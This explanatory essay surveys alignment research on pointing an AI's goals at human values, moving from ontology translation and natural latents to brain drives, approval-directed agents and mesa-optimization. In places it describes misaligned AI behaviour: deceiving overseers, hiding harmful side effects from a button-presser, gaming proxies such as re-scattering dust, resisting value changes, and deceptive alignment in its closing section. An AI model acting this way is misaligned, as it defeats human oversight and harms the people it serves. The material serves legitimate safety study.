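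De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies. It also always returns some best map, even if nothing in the new ontology matches what the agent cared about.

Demski objected to treating the pointers problem as translation because there may be no good translation, and an AI should then recognize this instead of using the best one available. He also thought people have preferences about how to handle such cases, so no general rule for matching models should decide for them. Wentworth was more optimistic that a general method exists, provided it reports an error when it finds no match. He agreed that it is not obvious what the AI should do then.

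In a review published with Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy suggests preparing for the crisis in advance. The agent starts with a loose model that leaves many probabilities open, and its utility function r applies to the states of that model. Each more detailed hypothesis must include a map ι from its states to those of the loose model, so the utility of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). This resembles de Blanc's translation, but the agent never has to search for a map after it adopts a new hypothesis. But it can consider only hypotheses that fit the loose model, so the designers have to make that model loose enough.

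Demski would also have the AI adopt the person's prior, meaning her starting beliefs and how she updates them. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she does not, it will make plans she has no reason to trust, even if it has her exact utility function. If she has good reason to trust the AI's world-model, then an AI that starts from her prior will come to trust that model too, so using her prior loses nothing. Many readers disliked the proposal because people's beliefs are full of errors. Demski replied that he means the prior people would endorse on reflection, which nobody yet knows how to specify.

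He illustrates the kind of trust he has in mind with a psychiatrist who has studied philosophy, holds a doctorate in research psychology and has just won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed someone is over their own. In the same way, people could believe that an AI tracks depression better than they do, even if it has no single variable for it. The AI's estimates must follow the truth by people's own standards. If the estimates only had to agree with people's own, the AI could succeed by deceiving them.

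### Compressed pointers

Demski uses the term "compressed pointer" for the goal of cooperating with people without yet knowing much about them. For example, a new assistant can want to help her employer on the first day, before she knows what the employer cares about. Her goal can be much simpler than the employer's values because she learns the details later.

The AI still has to learn these details, and behaviour alone is ambiguous. A man who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and be good at getting what he wants, or he may like coffee and reliably choose the opposite. Stuart Armstrong showed that preferring simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity, because someone who always acts to achieve a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always acts against it, and the two are about equally simple to describe. He concluded that designers have to supply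 assumptions about people.

Turner doubts that the second explanation is possible. He cannot make sense of an influence on someone's behaviour that favours ice cream but always pushes against eating it. He thinks people learn to understand one another partly by reusing the concepts they use to understand themselves. He and Demski eventually agreed that the assumptions Armstrong asks for could be a tendency to learn some concepts more readily than others.

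A compressed pointer also gives the AI a motive to change the people it refers to, as in the example of the drug that makes people want only the drug. Demski considers an AI that serves people's present values and would therefore judge handing out the drug to be a bad plan. If the AI keeps updating to whatever people currently want, its goal will be as inconsistent over time as they are. Basing the goal on the values people held when the AI was switched on would make it more stable, but the AI might then resist when they change their minds.

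Another option, close to Armstrong's indifference, is for the AI to plan as if its actions could not affect the values of the person it serves. Demski's example is an AI that serves Sally and talks to her and Ben in the same room. Both are equally easy to persuade, but the AI plans as if only Ben could be persuaded. It therefore expects them to react differently to the same words, so its plans may make no sense.

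### Whether there is a target to hit

All these proposals assume that people have definite values for a pointer to refer to. Turner does not think people have utility functions. He describes human values as many separate influences on decisions, or "shards", that each make certain thoughts and actions more likely. He also questions why designers need a reward that fully matches their wishes, since people probably did not acquire their own values that way. He asks how to train an AI that reliably comes to care about people, in whatever terms it ends up thinking.

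Steiner argues that there are many ways to model a person as having values, and none is uniquely correct. He compares these models to fractions that approximate π. 22/7 is easier to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, so the right choice depends on what the fraction is for. He concludes that an AI should model people in a way they would approve of and satisfy the values in that model, rather than look for their True Values.

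Wentworth replied that someone with inconsistent preferences can be represented as a group of agents, each with its own utility function over latent variables, so the problem arises for each of them. He also imagined programming a robot with a utility function. An observer could describe the robot as atoms, circuits or code and attribute a different goal to it at each level, but "the utility function I programmed" would still refer to one definite thing.

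The robot example does not settle the dispute, because Turner and Steiner doubt that people contain anything like that piece of code. But the pointers problem remains even if they are right. In Turner's account, shards respond to latent variables in a person's world-model. If a shard moves someone to comfort a friend who seems unhappy, an AI trying to help still has to find out what "unhappy" refers to.

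Richard Ngo made a different objection, that two problems were being treated as one. A highly capable AI will probably understand what people mean by an English sentence, so finding the concept may be easy. Getting the AI to care about it is a separate problem. An alien, for example, could learn exactly what human happiness is and not care about it. A later commenter thought language models had largely solved the first problem, since they understand a request to pass the butter without anyone defining butter mathematically.

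Wentworth answered Ngo that even if the concept exists somewhere inside the AI, people still need a way to pick it out when they train the AI. Suppose they train an AI to maximize how often a woman presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what she wants and still give her a design with harmful side effects, as long as she is unlikely to notice them before pressing. Similarly, in the labelling example, a system can have an excellent concept of a bridge and still act on the concept of what people marked.

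### Concepts that any observer would share

If some concepts are so closely tied to the structure of the world that every good world-model contains them, an AI could find them without copying anyone's model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025, *Natural Latents*) work out when this is certain. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable, Λ, is a function of whichever one Bob uses, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers.

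They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either part is enough to find it. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one part provide no further information about those in the other.

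Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' variables satisfy mediation, and prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable, Λ, also satisfies redundancy. If it does, Λ is part of what X₁ and X₂ have in common. Bob's variable contains everything they have in common because it satisfies mediation, so it determines Λ. For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee must hold for both choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Λ on their own, which means Λ satisfies redundancy.

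For example, suppose two photographs show the same kettle, which is red or blue, and each photograph may also have a random speck. If Alice's variable is the colour, it meets both conditions. Bob's variable might include both the colour and whether the first photograph has a speck, but anyone who knows Bob's variable also knows the colour. If Alice's variable had included the speck too, someone who knew only the colour could not have worked out her variable.

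Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose two gauges each read high half the time and agree 90 percent of the time. No quantity that varies can be determined with certainty from the first gauge alone and also from the second alone, so any variable that could explain why they tend to agree fails the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results also hold approximately, so if the conditions are nearly met, the translation is only slightly uncertain. They expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate.

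The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it preserves what someone cares about. For example, a woman hears creaking upstairs and downstairs and attributes it to a ghost's mood. She can infer the mood from the creaking on either floor, and the two noises are otherwise unrelated. An AI makes the same predictions but attributes the creaking to the wind. By the theorem, the ghost's mood is a function of the wind, so her wish for a calm ghost becomes a wish for still air. If the ghost had no observable effects, the theorem would not guarantee a translation. If believing in the ghost made her predict different noises than the AI does, the two would no longer agree on the observables.

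Researchers have applied the theory to few concepts that matter for human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups, biased coins and trees as examples and rarely discussing anything like friendship or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from balls, oranges and a particular dog called Fido to monogamy and consciousness, but does not yet work through any of them.

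The replies suggest why the later cases will be difficult. One commenter doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because rocking chairs and airplane seats may have only one thing in common, that a person can sit in them. Another asked whether it is dishonest to set a trap that makes ants carry poison home as food. If honesty applies only between parties who communicate as rough equals, a far more capable AI might not apply it to people. A third pointed out that "dishonest" partly means "bad", so whether an ambush in war counts as dishonest depends on whether one approves of it. An observer who made all the same predictions as someone else, but approved of none of the same things, could then disagree with her about which acts are dishonest.

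Few people work on such questions. The 2025 Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions. Wentworth's post is still a reference for them, and an overview of open problems in alignment linked to it again in August 2026.

*Half-baked idea*, an informal proposal from February 2025, tries to avoid assuming that all minds converge on the same concepts. Its example is an AI that watches a room full of animals through a camera and should care about the animals, not their images. The designers describe how objects that people can easily handle or follow move, including their typical speeds and the continuity of their motion. The AI then looks for a world-model with as many such objects as possible, within some limit on complexity. A model of the whole world contains more of them than a model of the screen,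 so the AI should settle on the real animals. A commenter objected that the AI might find the specified properties in atoms or cells, and that the proposal leaves too much of the work to the designers. The proposal also doesn't work out the limit on complexity, and without one the AI could add any number of objects to its model.

### How far people resemble the rest of an agent

An AI that learns from labels is in much the same position as the stair-builder. The goal "what the labellers marked as a bridge" corresponds to the stair-builder's goal of a good verdict, except that the AI learned it. In both cases the judge's beliefs are part of the channel, and a sufficiently capable subsystem or AI can influence them.

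The parallel is weaker for concepts. The designer of an agent can give its planner and utility module the same variables, or update the module whenever the world-model changes. The stair-builder's brief works because both sides measure floor height the same way. Nobody can rebuild a person's world-model to match an AI's, and people don't have a utility module that an AI could run on each imagined future. At best, the AI can ask people about a few descriptions of that future, as in the unreported genocide example.

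The reasons for using a pointer also differ. The stair-builder's brief is meant to save work, whereas an AI that serves people starts with a compressed pointer only because nobody can write their values down. The AI may have enough capacity to learn those values in detail and, like a successor agent, can fill in the pointer over time.

An agent can also replace a subsystem's concepts when they are mistaken. If the house-builder adopts a better theory of how staircases bear weight, it can rewrite the brief without asking the stair-builder. But an AI that finds a mistake in someone's concept of depression can't simply substitute its own, because her values are the standard it is supposed to meet. According to Demski, it needs a revision that she would endorse, and finding one again depends on how well it understands her.

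## Innate drives, learned concepts and imagined approval in the brain

Most people come to care about their families and to fear death, but everyone has to learn the concepts of family and death. The inborn parts of the brain therefore have to steer people by concepts that those parts do not contain. A designer has the same problem if she wants an AI to value something it has not yet learned about.

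### What the genome can specify

Turner (2022), in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome*, considers a designer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably contain a good concept of a tree. But before training, the designer can't know which circuits will encode this concept or how, so she can't write a program in advance that reads off the AI's estimate of how many trees there are.

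Turner argues that the human genome has the same limitation:

1. A person's world-model is probably in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections.
2. The concept of death therefore forms in a place, and in a code, that nobody could predict before birth. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. An inborn circuit needs inputs in predictable places, so the genome cannot specify one that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death.
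4. The fear of death must therefore arise indirectly, from simpler inborn machinery and from learning.

The same reasoning rules out inborn detectors for thoughts about cheating on a partner, for sunk costs and for another person's higher status. It allows detectors that connect to the sense organs, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. For example, the genome could specify a circuit that responds to cute faces and triggers a reward.

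Twin studies suggest that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases, and *The Heritability of Human Values* (2022) uses behaviour genetics to criticize Turner's wider theory of values. But genetic influence alone does not refute his argument, because genes could make one person more cautious than another by changing how strongly pain affects learning, without any circuit that recognizes the concept of risk.

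A more direct objection is that concepts might form in predictable places. If everyone first learns to detect edges, then shapes, then people, the concept of a person might always form in the same position relative to the others. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind organize themselves very differently. A circuit that checked the usual position would miss their concept of a person, yet blind people care about others too, so such a circuit cannot be the main reason people care about one another.

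This reply does not rule out finding a concept by example. The genome might contain a compressed description of a few trees, and the developed brain might then connect a drive to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. Turner admits that evolution could have found a method like this but thinks it unlikely. He personally estimated the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking to Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

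One reviewer of the post thought it had confused many readers. He argued that animals had control circuits long before they had a cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce. He concluded that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates the old fear circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because the reviewer's mechanism also relies on learning to connect concepts to drives. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to control the motivations of future AI, has tried to work out how that connection could form.

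### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two Subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The learning subsystem makes up over 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains inborn rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or feeling hungry and becoming less fertile when short of food.

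The steering subsystem can also act without the learning subsystem. Mice apparently have a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a diving bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex could not do this, because the genome cannot specify which of its neurons will learn to recognize such shapes, if any do. According to Byrnes, this is why visual information goes both to the cortex and to a simpler processor in the brainstem, the superior colliculus.

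The steering subsystem sends the learning subsystem rewards, which make some thoughts and actions more attractive than others, and training signals, which correct its predictions. The learning subsystem sends those predictions back. Some are specific, such as that salt is about to arrive in the mouth, and one is a general estimate of how well things are going. Byrnes calls the circuits that make these predictions Thought Assessors.

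The genome fixes where a Thought Assessor's output goes, and experience determines what activates the assessor. A circuit in the brainstem can therefore respond to the prediction "salt soon" without any information about the lever, rock or smell that triggered it. The prediction is a pointer from a fixed place in the brain to a learned concept.

Parts of this account are well supported. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in these deep regions can produce thirst, itching, nausea and the experience of social isolation, as Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not yet been peer reviewed. The review also draws on recent atlases of all the cell types in the mouse brain. The hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety, while the cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons but mostly repeat the same types.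 Chen and Macosko explain this by the same division into learning and steering. A general learning system can grow by adding copies of its parts, but every inborn rule may need its own special cells.

The atlases are consistent with the division but do not prove it, because they show which cells are where, not how the cells compute. Turner and Byrnes both think the cortex probably learns from scratch, but this is an assumption, and the Thought Assessors are Byrnes's hypothesis.

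The inborn rules are themselves stand-ins for survival and reproduction, which no circuit in the brain measures. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. The warming climate has changed when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate by day length, so their migration no longer matches the plants' growth.

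### What a chick follows

Newly hatched geese, ducks and chickens learn to recognize their mother and follow her, which biologists call filial imprinting. Byrnes uses it as a simple case of an inborn trigger that attaches to a learned concept. In *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (revised 2025), he sketches how it might work in geese:

1. A simple image processor in the brainstem responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother.
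2. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, each such response sends a training signal to a dedicated Thought Assessor, which learns to give a high output for whatever the gosling is looking at.
3. The training signals then stop for good. From now on, the Thought Assessor responds to that particular object, and the steering subsystem rewards the gosling for being near it or planning to get near it.

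In this sketch, the genome supplies a trigger, a time limit and a fixed output line, and the gosling's experience supplies the mother's appearance. The trigger must be very rough, because goslings without a mother will imprint on boots and boxes. Byrnes finds the sketch plausible but has not read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

Most experiments use chicks, which can walk soon after hatching. *When Shapes Are More Than Shapes* (2023) explains that researchers can keep them in complete darkness until a test, so any preference they show must be inborn. *Newborn Chicks Show Inherited Variability in Early Social Predispositions for Hen-Like Stimuli* (2017) describes a test in which chicks of three breeds could approach either a stuffed hen or a scrambled version of one. In their first five minutes of visual experience, the chicks preferred the intact hen (p < 0.001), with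 no significant difference between breeds. Over the whole test, the breeds did differ (p = 0.028), and two of them would have seemed to have no preference, so a test that lasts too long can easily miss the inborn preference.

Chicks prefer hens because of the arrangement of features in the hen's face, according to *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects* (2016). Two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face also preferred pictures of human faces to scrambled ones, so the preference is not specific to hens.

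Experience quickly adds to this preference. Looking at a conspicuous object for as little as 15 minutes can create a learned attachment, and *Stability and Individual Variability of Social Attachment in Imprinting* (2021) notes that this attachment is stronger for objects that chicks approach spontaneously. In *The Power of Innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) trained chicks with either a rotating stuffed jungle fowl or a rotating red box with a light in it. The chicks always approached the fowl more during training, but the activity of c-fos, a gene associated with changes in the brain during learning, was higher in those trained with the box. Perhaps the box required more learning because the chicks had no inborn preference to build on.

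Experiments with brain damage separate the inborn preference from the learned one. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019) reports that when researchers destroy a forebrain region critical for imprinting, chicks trained with an artificial object, such as a coloured box, lose their preference for it, but chicks trained with a stuffed jungle fowl keep part of theirs. This supports the two separate components in Byrnes's sketch, but it does not show that the inborn component trains the learned one. The inborn component also seems to attract chicks directly.

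An imprinted bird's pointer refers to its mother only because, in nature, she is nearly always the first suitable object the bird sees. If that object is a boot, the bird imprints on the boot, and Byrnes's sketch includes no mechanism to correct the mistake.

Other inborn reactions would have to be open to correction by experience. Byrnes gives the example of a small child who is afraid of unfamiliar adults. He suggests that the brainstem uses simple cues to detect an adult and triggers fear unless the Thought Assessors predict comfort. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the child relaxes, and the Thought Assessors learn to predict comfort when this person next appears. The inborn trigger still responds to every adult, but the child is no longer afraid of this one. Byrnes also offers this sketch as an exercise and does not claim that children's brains work this way.

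### Salt that rats had never wanted

A drive such as hunger also has to change what an animal wants according to the state of its body. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether this can happen in a bodily state that the animal has never experienced. They trained 12 rats in a cage with three levers. When one lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube then released a salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was 9 percent sodium chloride, about three times the concentration in seawater. Another lever signalled a sugar solution, and the third signalled nothing. The rats learned to retreat from the salt lever and to nibble the sugar lever.

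After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain signals of a severe lack of salt. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. None of the rats had tasted salt in this state, so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant.

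Later that day, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats the solution again, and the rats showed signs of enjoyment, such as licking their paws, about 40 times as often as on any earlier day. When tested again five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats had partly returned to avoiding the lever.

Twelve rats is a small group, but essentially all of them changed at once, and the results with the other levers show that the drugs did not simply make every lever attractive. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made the rats readier to treat any lever as desirable. A later study, *Limbic Control over the Homeostatic Need for Sodium* (2019), found a matching change in rats' dopamine neurons, which are involved in reward. The neurons' activity fell below normal when the rats tasted salt in an ordinary state, but after salt depletion, the taste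 of salt raised it even more than sugar had.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula in which the current attraction of a cue is

r + log κ + γV(next).

Here r is the value the animal has learned, κ reflects the present state of its body, and the last term covers what comes later. Suppose r is −2 for the salt lever and the last term is 0. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0, the attraction is −2, and the lever repels the rat. If the lack of salt raises κ to 100, log κ is about 4.6 and the attraction becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6.

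With the same κ, however, the lever that signalled nothing would have an attraction of 0 + 4.6 = 4.6, but the rats almost never approached it. So κ must apply only to cues for salt. The rats must have remembered which lever signalled salt, separately from remembering that it signalled something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge agree that the change depends on a memory of the salty sensation, to which the brain can assign a new value.

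Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, explains the result with his two subsystems. The lever activates the prediction "salt soon" both before and after the injection. An inborn rule in the steering subsystem makes that prediction unwelcome when the body has enough salt and welcome when it doesn't, so the rat has nothing new to learn.

The experiment does not establish where in the brain this rule is. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge looked for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. They found large increases in parts of the striatum and cortex, which belong to Byrnes's learning subsystem, and in the midbrain, which belongs to the steering subsystem. Byrnes places the rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem because his theory requires it to be there.

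### Rats that had to learn they were thirsty for sugar water

An older experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict the salt result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Dickinson and Balleine then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

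According to Byrnes, the brains of the inexperienced rats contained everything needed to make the right choice. The learning subsystem contained the information that the lever led to sugar water, and the steering subsystem had a rule that made drinking rewarding during thirst. But when the rats looked at the lever, the steering subsystem received no specific prediction of drinking, so the rule wasn't triggered.

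He suspects the difference is timing. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for 8 seconds and the solution arrived as it withdrew. In the other experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to a container and open a flap before it could drink. If specific predictions fade over a few seconds or steps, the rat pressing the lever has only its general estimate of how well things are going, which it learned while hungry.

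One of Balleine's 1992 studies supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when they were full, but they rarely then opened the flap covering the food. The smell of food behind the flap could also explain this, but Byrnes reports that a more careful study in 1995 again found that rats needed less relearning for immediate results than for distant ones. Robinson and Berridge emphasize a different feature of their experiment, a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive. The two explanations are compatible, and neither experiment directly tested one against the other.

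### Reacting to what someone else feels

Byrnes thinks the desire to be liked and admired is inborn, because it appears in very young children and even when admiration brings no practical benefit. But no sense organ detects another person's opinion the way the tongue detects salt. If a man's acquaintance, Rita, implies in a remark about politics that she thinks he is stupid, he has to understand the remark to feel hurt. His concepts of Rita, politics and stupidity are all in the learning subsystem. Byrnes calls the difficulty of connecting the inborn desire to these learned concepts a symbol grounding problem.

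Byrnes's proposed solution begins with a Thought Assessor that predicts cringing. A person who has been hit in the stomach has learned to cringe at the thought of it. Seeing somebody else get hit activates some of the same concepts, so it produces a weaker form of the prediction. The steering subsystem then receives a brief sign of what the other person is feeling, which Byrnes calls a transient empathetic simulation.

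Inborn circuits could combine this sign with the person's own state and how much he likes the other person. A sign that someone else is happy could therefore lead to shared pleasure or to envy.

The evidence for this step is much weaker than the evidence for the salt result. Byrnes relies partly on introspection, reporting that he feels proudest at the exact moment when he imagines a friend being impressed. He also says he cannot think of another way to build most social instincts within his model, but this argument is only as convincing as the model.

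In later posts, Byrnes proposes an inborn drive called Approval Reward. A person who takes pride in being honest gets a small, immediate reward whenever he thinks of himself as honest. Byrnes believes that this pride comes from admiring at least one person who values honesty.

### Approval-directed agents

Byrnes's interest in pride comes from the approval-directed agent, a proposal that AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer, as he is now, would most approve of, rather than planning ahead to maximize the total approval it will receive. If he would not want the agent to lie to him, the agent doesn't lie, even if the lie would please him later.

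In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski presents this as the counterpart of the observation-utility agent, aimed at the hard problem of wireheading. The current person judges the plan, just as an observation-utility agent evaluates plans with its current utility function. For example, if a drug makes people want only the drug, someone who has not taken it will normally disapprove of a plan to hand it out.

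Christiano hoped to build such agents with a family of training methods called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a person works with copies of an AI and a new AI learns to imitate the result. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-Based Approval-Directed Agents", for IDA Skeptics*, doubts that these methods would work very well, but thinks the idea of an approval-directed agent may still be worth keeping because people sometimes behave like one.

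### Why Alex does not trick Hugh

In Byrnes's example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, and Hugh values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and he may be certain that he could win it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex, and he drops it.

Suppose Alex has made a mistake at work and can either admit it or hide it so well that Hugh will never find out. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

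| Plan | Real Hugh's approval later | Imagined Hugh's verdict now |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the mistake | 4 | 6 |
| Hide the mistake | 8 | −5 |

Alex would hide the mistake if he cared only about the approval he would later receive, but he admits it if he goes by the imagined Hugh's verdict. He also admits it if he adds the two columns, because admitting the mistake totals 10 and hiding it totals 3.

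In Byrnes's account, the imagined Hugh is one influence among several, so other considerations can outweigh pride. If hiding the mistake would also save Alex's job, and the job is worth another 10 to him, that plan scores 13 and he hides the mistake.

A commenter suggested that Alex might be afraid of turning Hugh against him if the truth came out. This fear is surely part of why many people are honest. But Byrnes thinks that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. Fear of discovery would not explain those cases. Byrnes offers no experiment that separates pride from habit or from a general dislike of lying, so the role of Approval Reward in these cases remains a hypothesis.

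### What the imagined judge can get wrong

Demski had named two difficulties with approval-directed agents, and Byrnes explains why both are serious. One is that the AI needs a learned model of its human overseer to judge its plans, and that model may be wrong. A person considers several plans a second in daily life, or millions a year, and useful AI systems might need billions or trillions of judgments. No human overseer could supply that many, or even read the plans, since the AI would express them in terms of its own world-model.

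Alex has the same difficulty. As Byrnes notes, Alex responds to his belief about what Hugh values, and the real Hugh may be less honest than Alex thinks. The imagined Hugh is a pointer to the real one and, like the brief given to the stair-builder, contains only what somebody has put into it.

The other difficulty is that a judge can assess only what he understands. Byrnes imagines an AI that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" while inventing nanotechnology. The overseer does not know what this means, so a faithful model of his judgment gives no useful guidance about it. Similarly, a weak chess player might disapprove of a sacrifice that wins the game ten moves later. Demski therefore asks how an approval-directed agent could compete with one that plans ahead freely.

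A commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated overseer can follow. New concepts usually come from older ones, so the AI might be able to explain them step by step, and the overseer should reject any that are nonsense. This would help only if the explanations are accurate as well as persuasive.

Another commenter wondered whether people have the same difficulty, and suggested that the most intelligent people may prefer mathematics to philosophy or long-term strategy because others can check mathematical results more easily. If so, the human example would not show that the problem can be solved. Byrnes replied that he was making the narrower point that a physicist can try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, even though neither could assess her work on string theory.

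Imagined approval may therefore guide conduct even where it cannot guide technical choices. Alex can imagine Hugh condemning faked results even if Hugh would not understand the experiment. But Alex first has to recognize that a particular step amounts to faking results, which may be the hardest part in unfamiliar work.

The same commenter then asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good, since he could see "no feedback loop to correct it". Byrnes answered that his post did not offer a plan for aligning AI and that he did not have one. He studies pride to understand what a brain can do, just as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like a bird. For this purpose, it is enough that a few people sometimes act this way. His answer does not resolve the objection for an AI built on imagined approval.

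A living Hugh can correct Alex's picture of him by reacting to what Alex does, as long as Alex does not hide it. A dead or fictional role model cannot react, so Alex could gradually start to imagine that the role model approves of whatever Alex already wants to do. Choosing a different role model could also change the result. One commenter asked what would happen if an AI came to want the approval of its fellow AIs rather than that of people. Even Hugh's reactions can only make Alex's picture of him more accurate, which does not help if Hugh is wrong about what is good.

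## Trained models whose goal refers to the training signal

Some of Alex's motives came to refer to his picture of Hugh as he learned, without anyone choosing which ones would. Something similar can happen when engineers train an AI model. They choose a performance measure and a procedure that adjusts the model to score better on it, but they do not write the model's goal. If the model ends up with a goal that points to something, training produced that pointer through many small adjustments.

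*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of the vocabulary for this case. The base objective is the measure that training optimizes. A trained model is a mesa-optimizer if it runs its own search, comparing actions or plans by an objective represented inside it. ("Mesa" is Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta".) A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it does not search for anything, even though its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle. Similarly, an image classifier can make very few mistakes without comparing any options.

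The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, not a small agent inside it, and describes the kind of algorithm the network runs. In the house example, the trained model corresponds to the stair-builder, and the training process, together with the people who set it up, corresponds to the agent that handed out the job.

### Why training might find an optimizer

Some tasks do not require search. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model trained to play it needs to learn nothing more. Chess has too many positions for a few rules to be enough, and the best chess programs of 2019 searched through possible moves because their programmers had built the search in. Hubinger and colleagues think that a simple network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like this search.

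They illustrate the point with a small model. Suppose the world contains N kinds of situation, each needing a different response. Training has a budget of P bits, where each bit halves the range of responses still under consideration. It can spend the budget on ready-made responses, which have to cover all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) of the budget on a model that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

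(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With 5 kinds of situation, ready-made responses provide 200 bits each, while spending everything on search provides 100. With 100 kinds of situation, ready-made responses provide only 10 bits each and search still provides 100. Search becomes the better investment once there are more than 10 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable assumptions, but it shows why variety favours search.

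Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated behaviour. The route through a long maze has many turns to write down, but a program that solves mazes is fairly short. A training process that favours short programs might therefore find the maze-solver even if it only trains on one maze. Demski and Garrabrant call this "passing the buck", because one search finds another program that can do the searching.

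### The goals a found optimizer can afford

Biological evolution is the usual example of a search that found optimizers. It selects organisms by how well they pass on their genes. Plants carry out fixed responses, while people make plans, including plans for new inventions such as computers. But people rarely plan to spread their genes. They care about food, friends, sex and avoiding pain, and some decide not to have children.

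Hubinger and colleagues explain this by the amount of computation such a goal would require. To learn not to stub its toe, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a hurt toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Ordinary children don't have to work this out, because generations of selection have made them dislike pain, and avoiding pain usually helps. Early humans also had no way to find out that DNA existed, so a goal that referred to it would have needed an inborn theory of genetics. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy, and say the analogy would not survive close scrutiny.

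The mesa-optimizer is in the stair-builder's position. If it had to trace every action's effect on the base objective, it would have little computing left for planning. A proxy saves that effort, if it has been reliable in training. Designers who penalize slow models may get fewer mesa-optimizers, but those that do arise are more likely to pursue proxies.

Such a proxy can fail when conditions change. If engineers train a robot to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. The difference appears only in a maze with, for example, blue doors and red chairs. A cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible also scores well, until it learns that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.

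Sometimes the training data contains enough information to identify the right goal, but the training process still cannot select for it. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective rewards the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But training selects models by what they do, and a model whose goal is light behaves the same as one whose goal is pressing buttons, since both press as often as they can.

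### Three ways to score well

Varied training exposes more and more of these proxies, so a model that keeps scoring well must take account of the base objective in some form. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three ways it can do so:

- Built in (they call this internal alignment): training adjusts the model's own goal until it matches the base objective.
- Pointing (corrigible alignment): the model's goal refers to whatever its world-model represents as the base objective. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, a post named after the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, calls it a "robust pointer to a model of the base objective".
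- Instrumental (deceptive alignment): the model has some other goal and meets the base objective only because doing so helps with that goal later.

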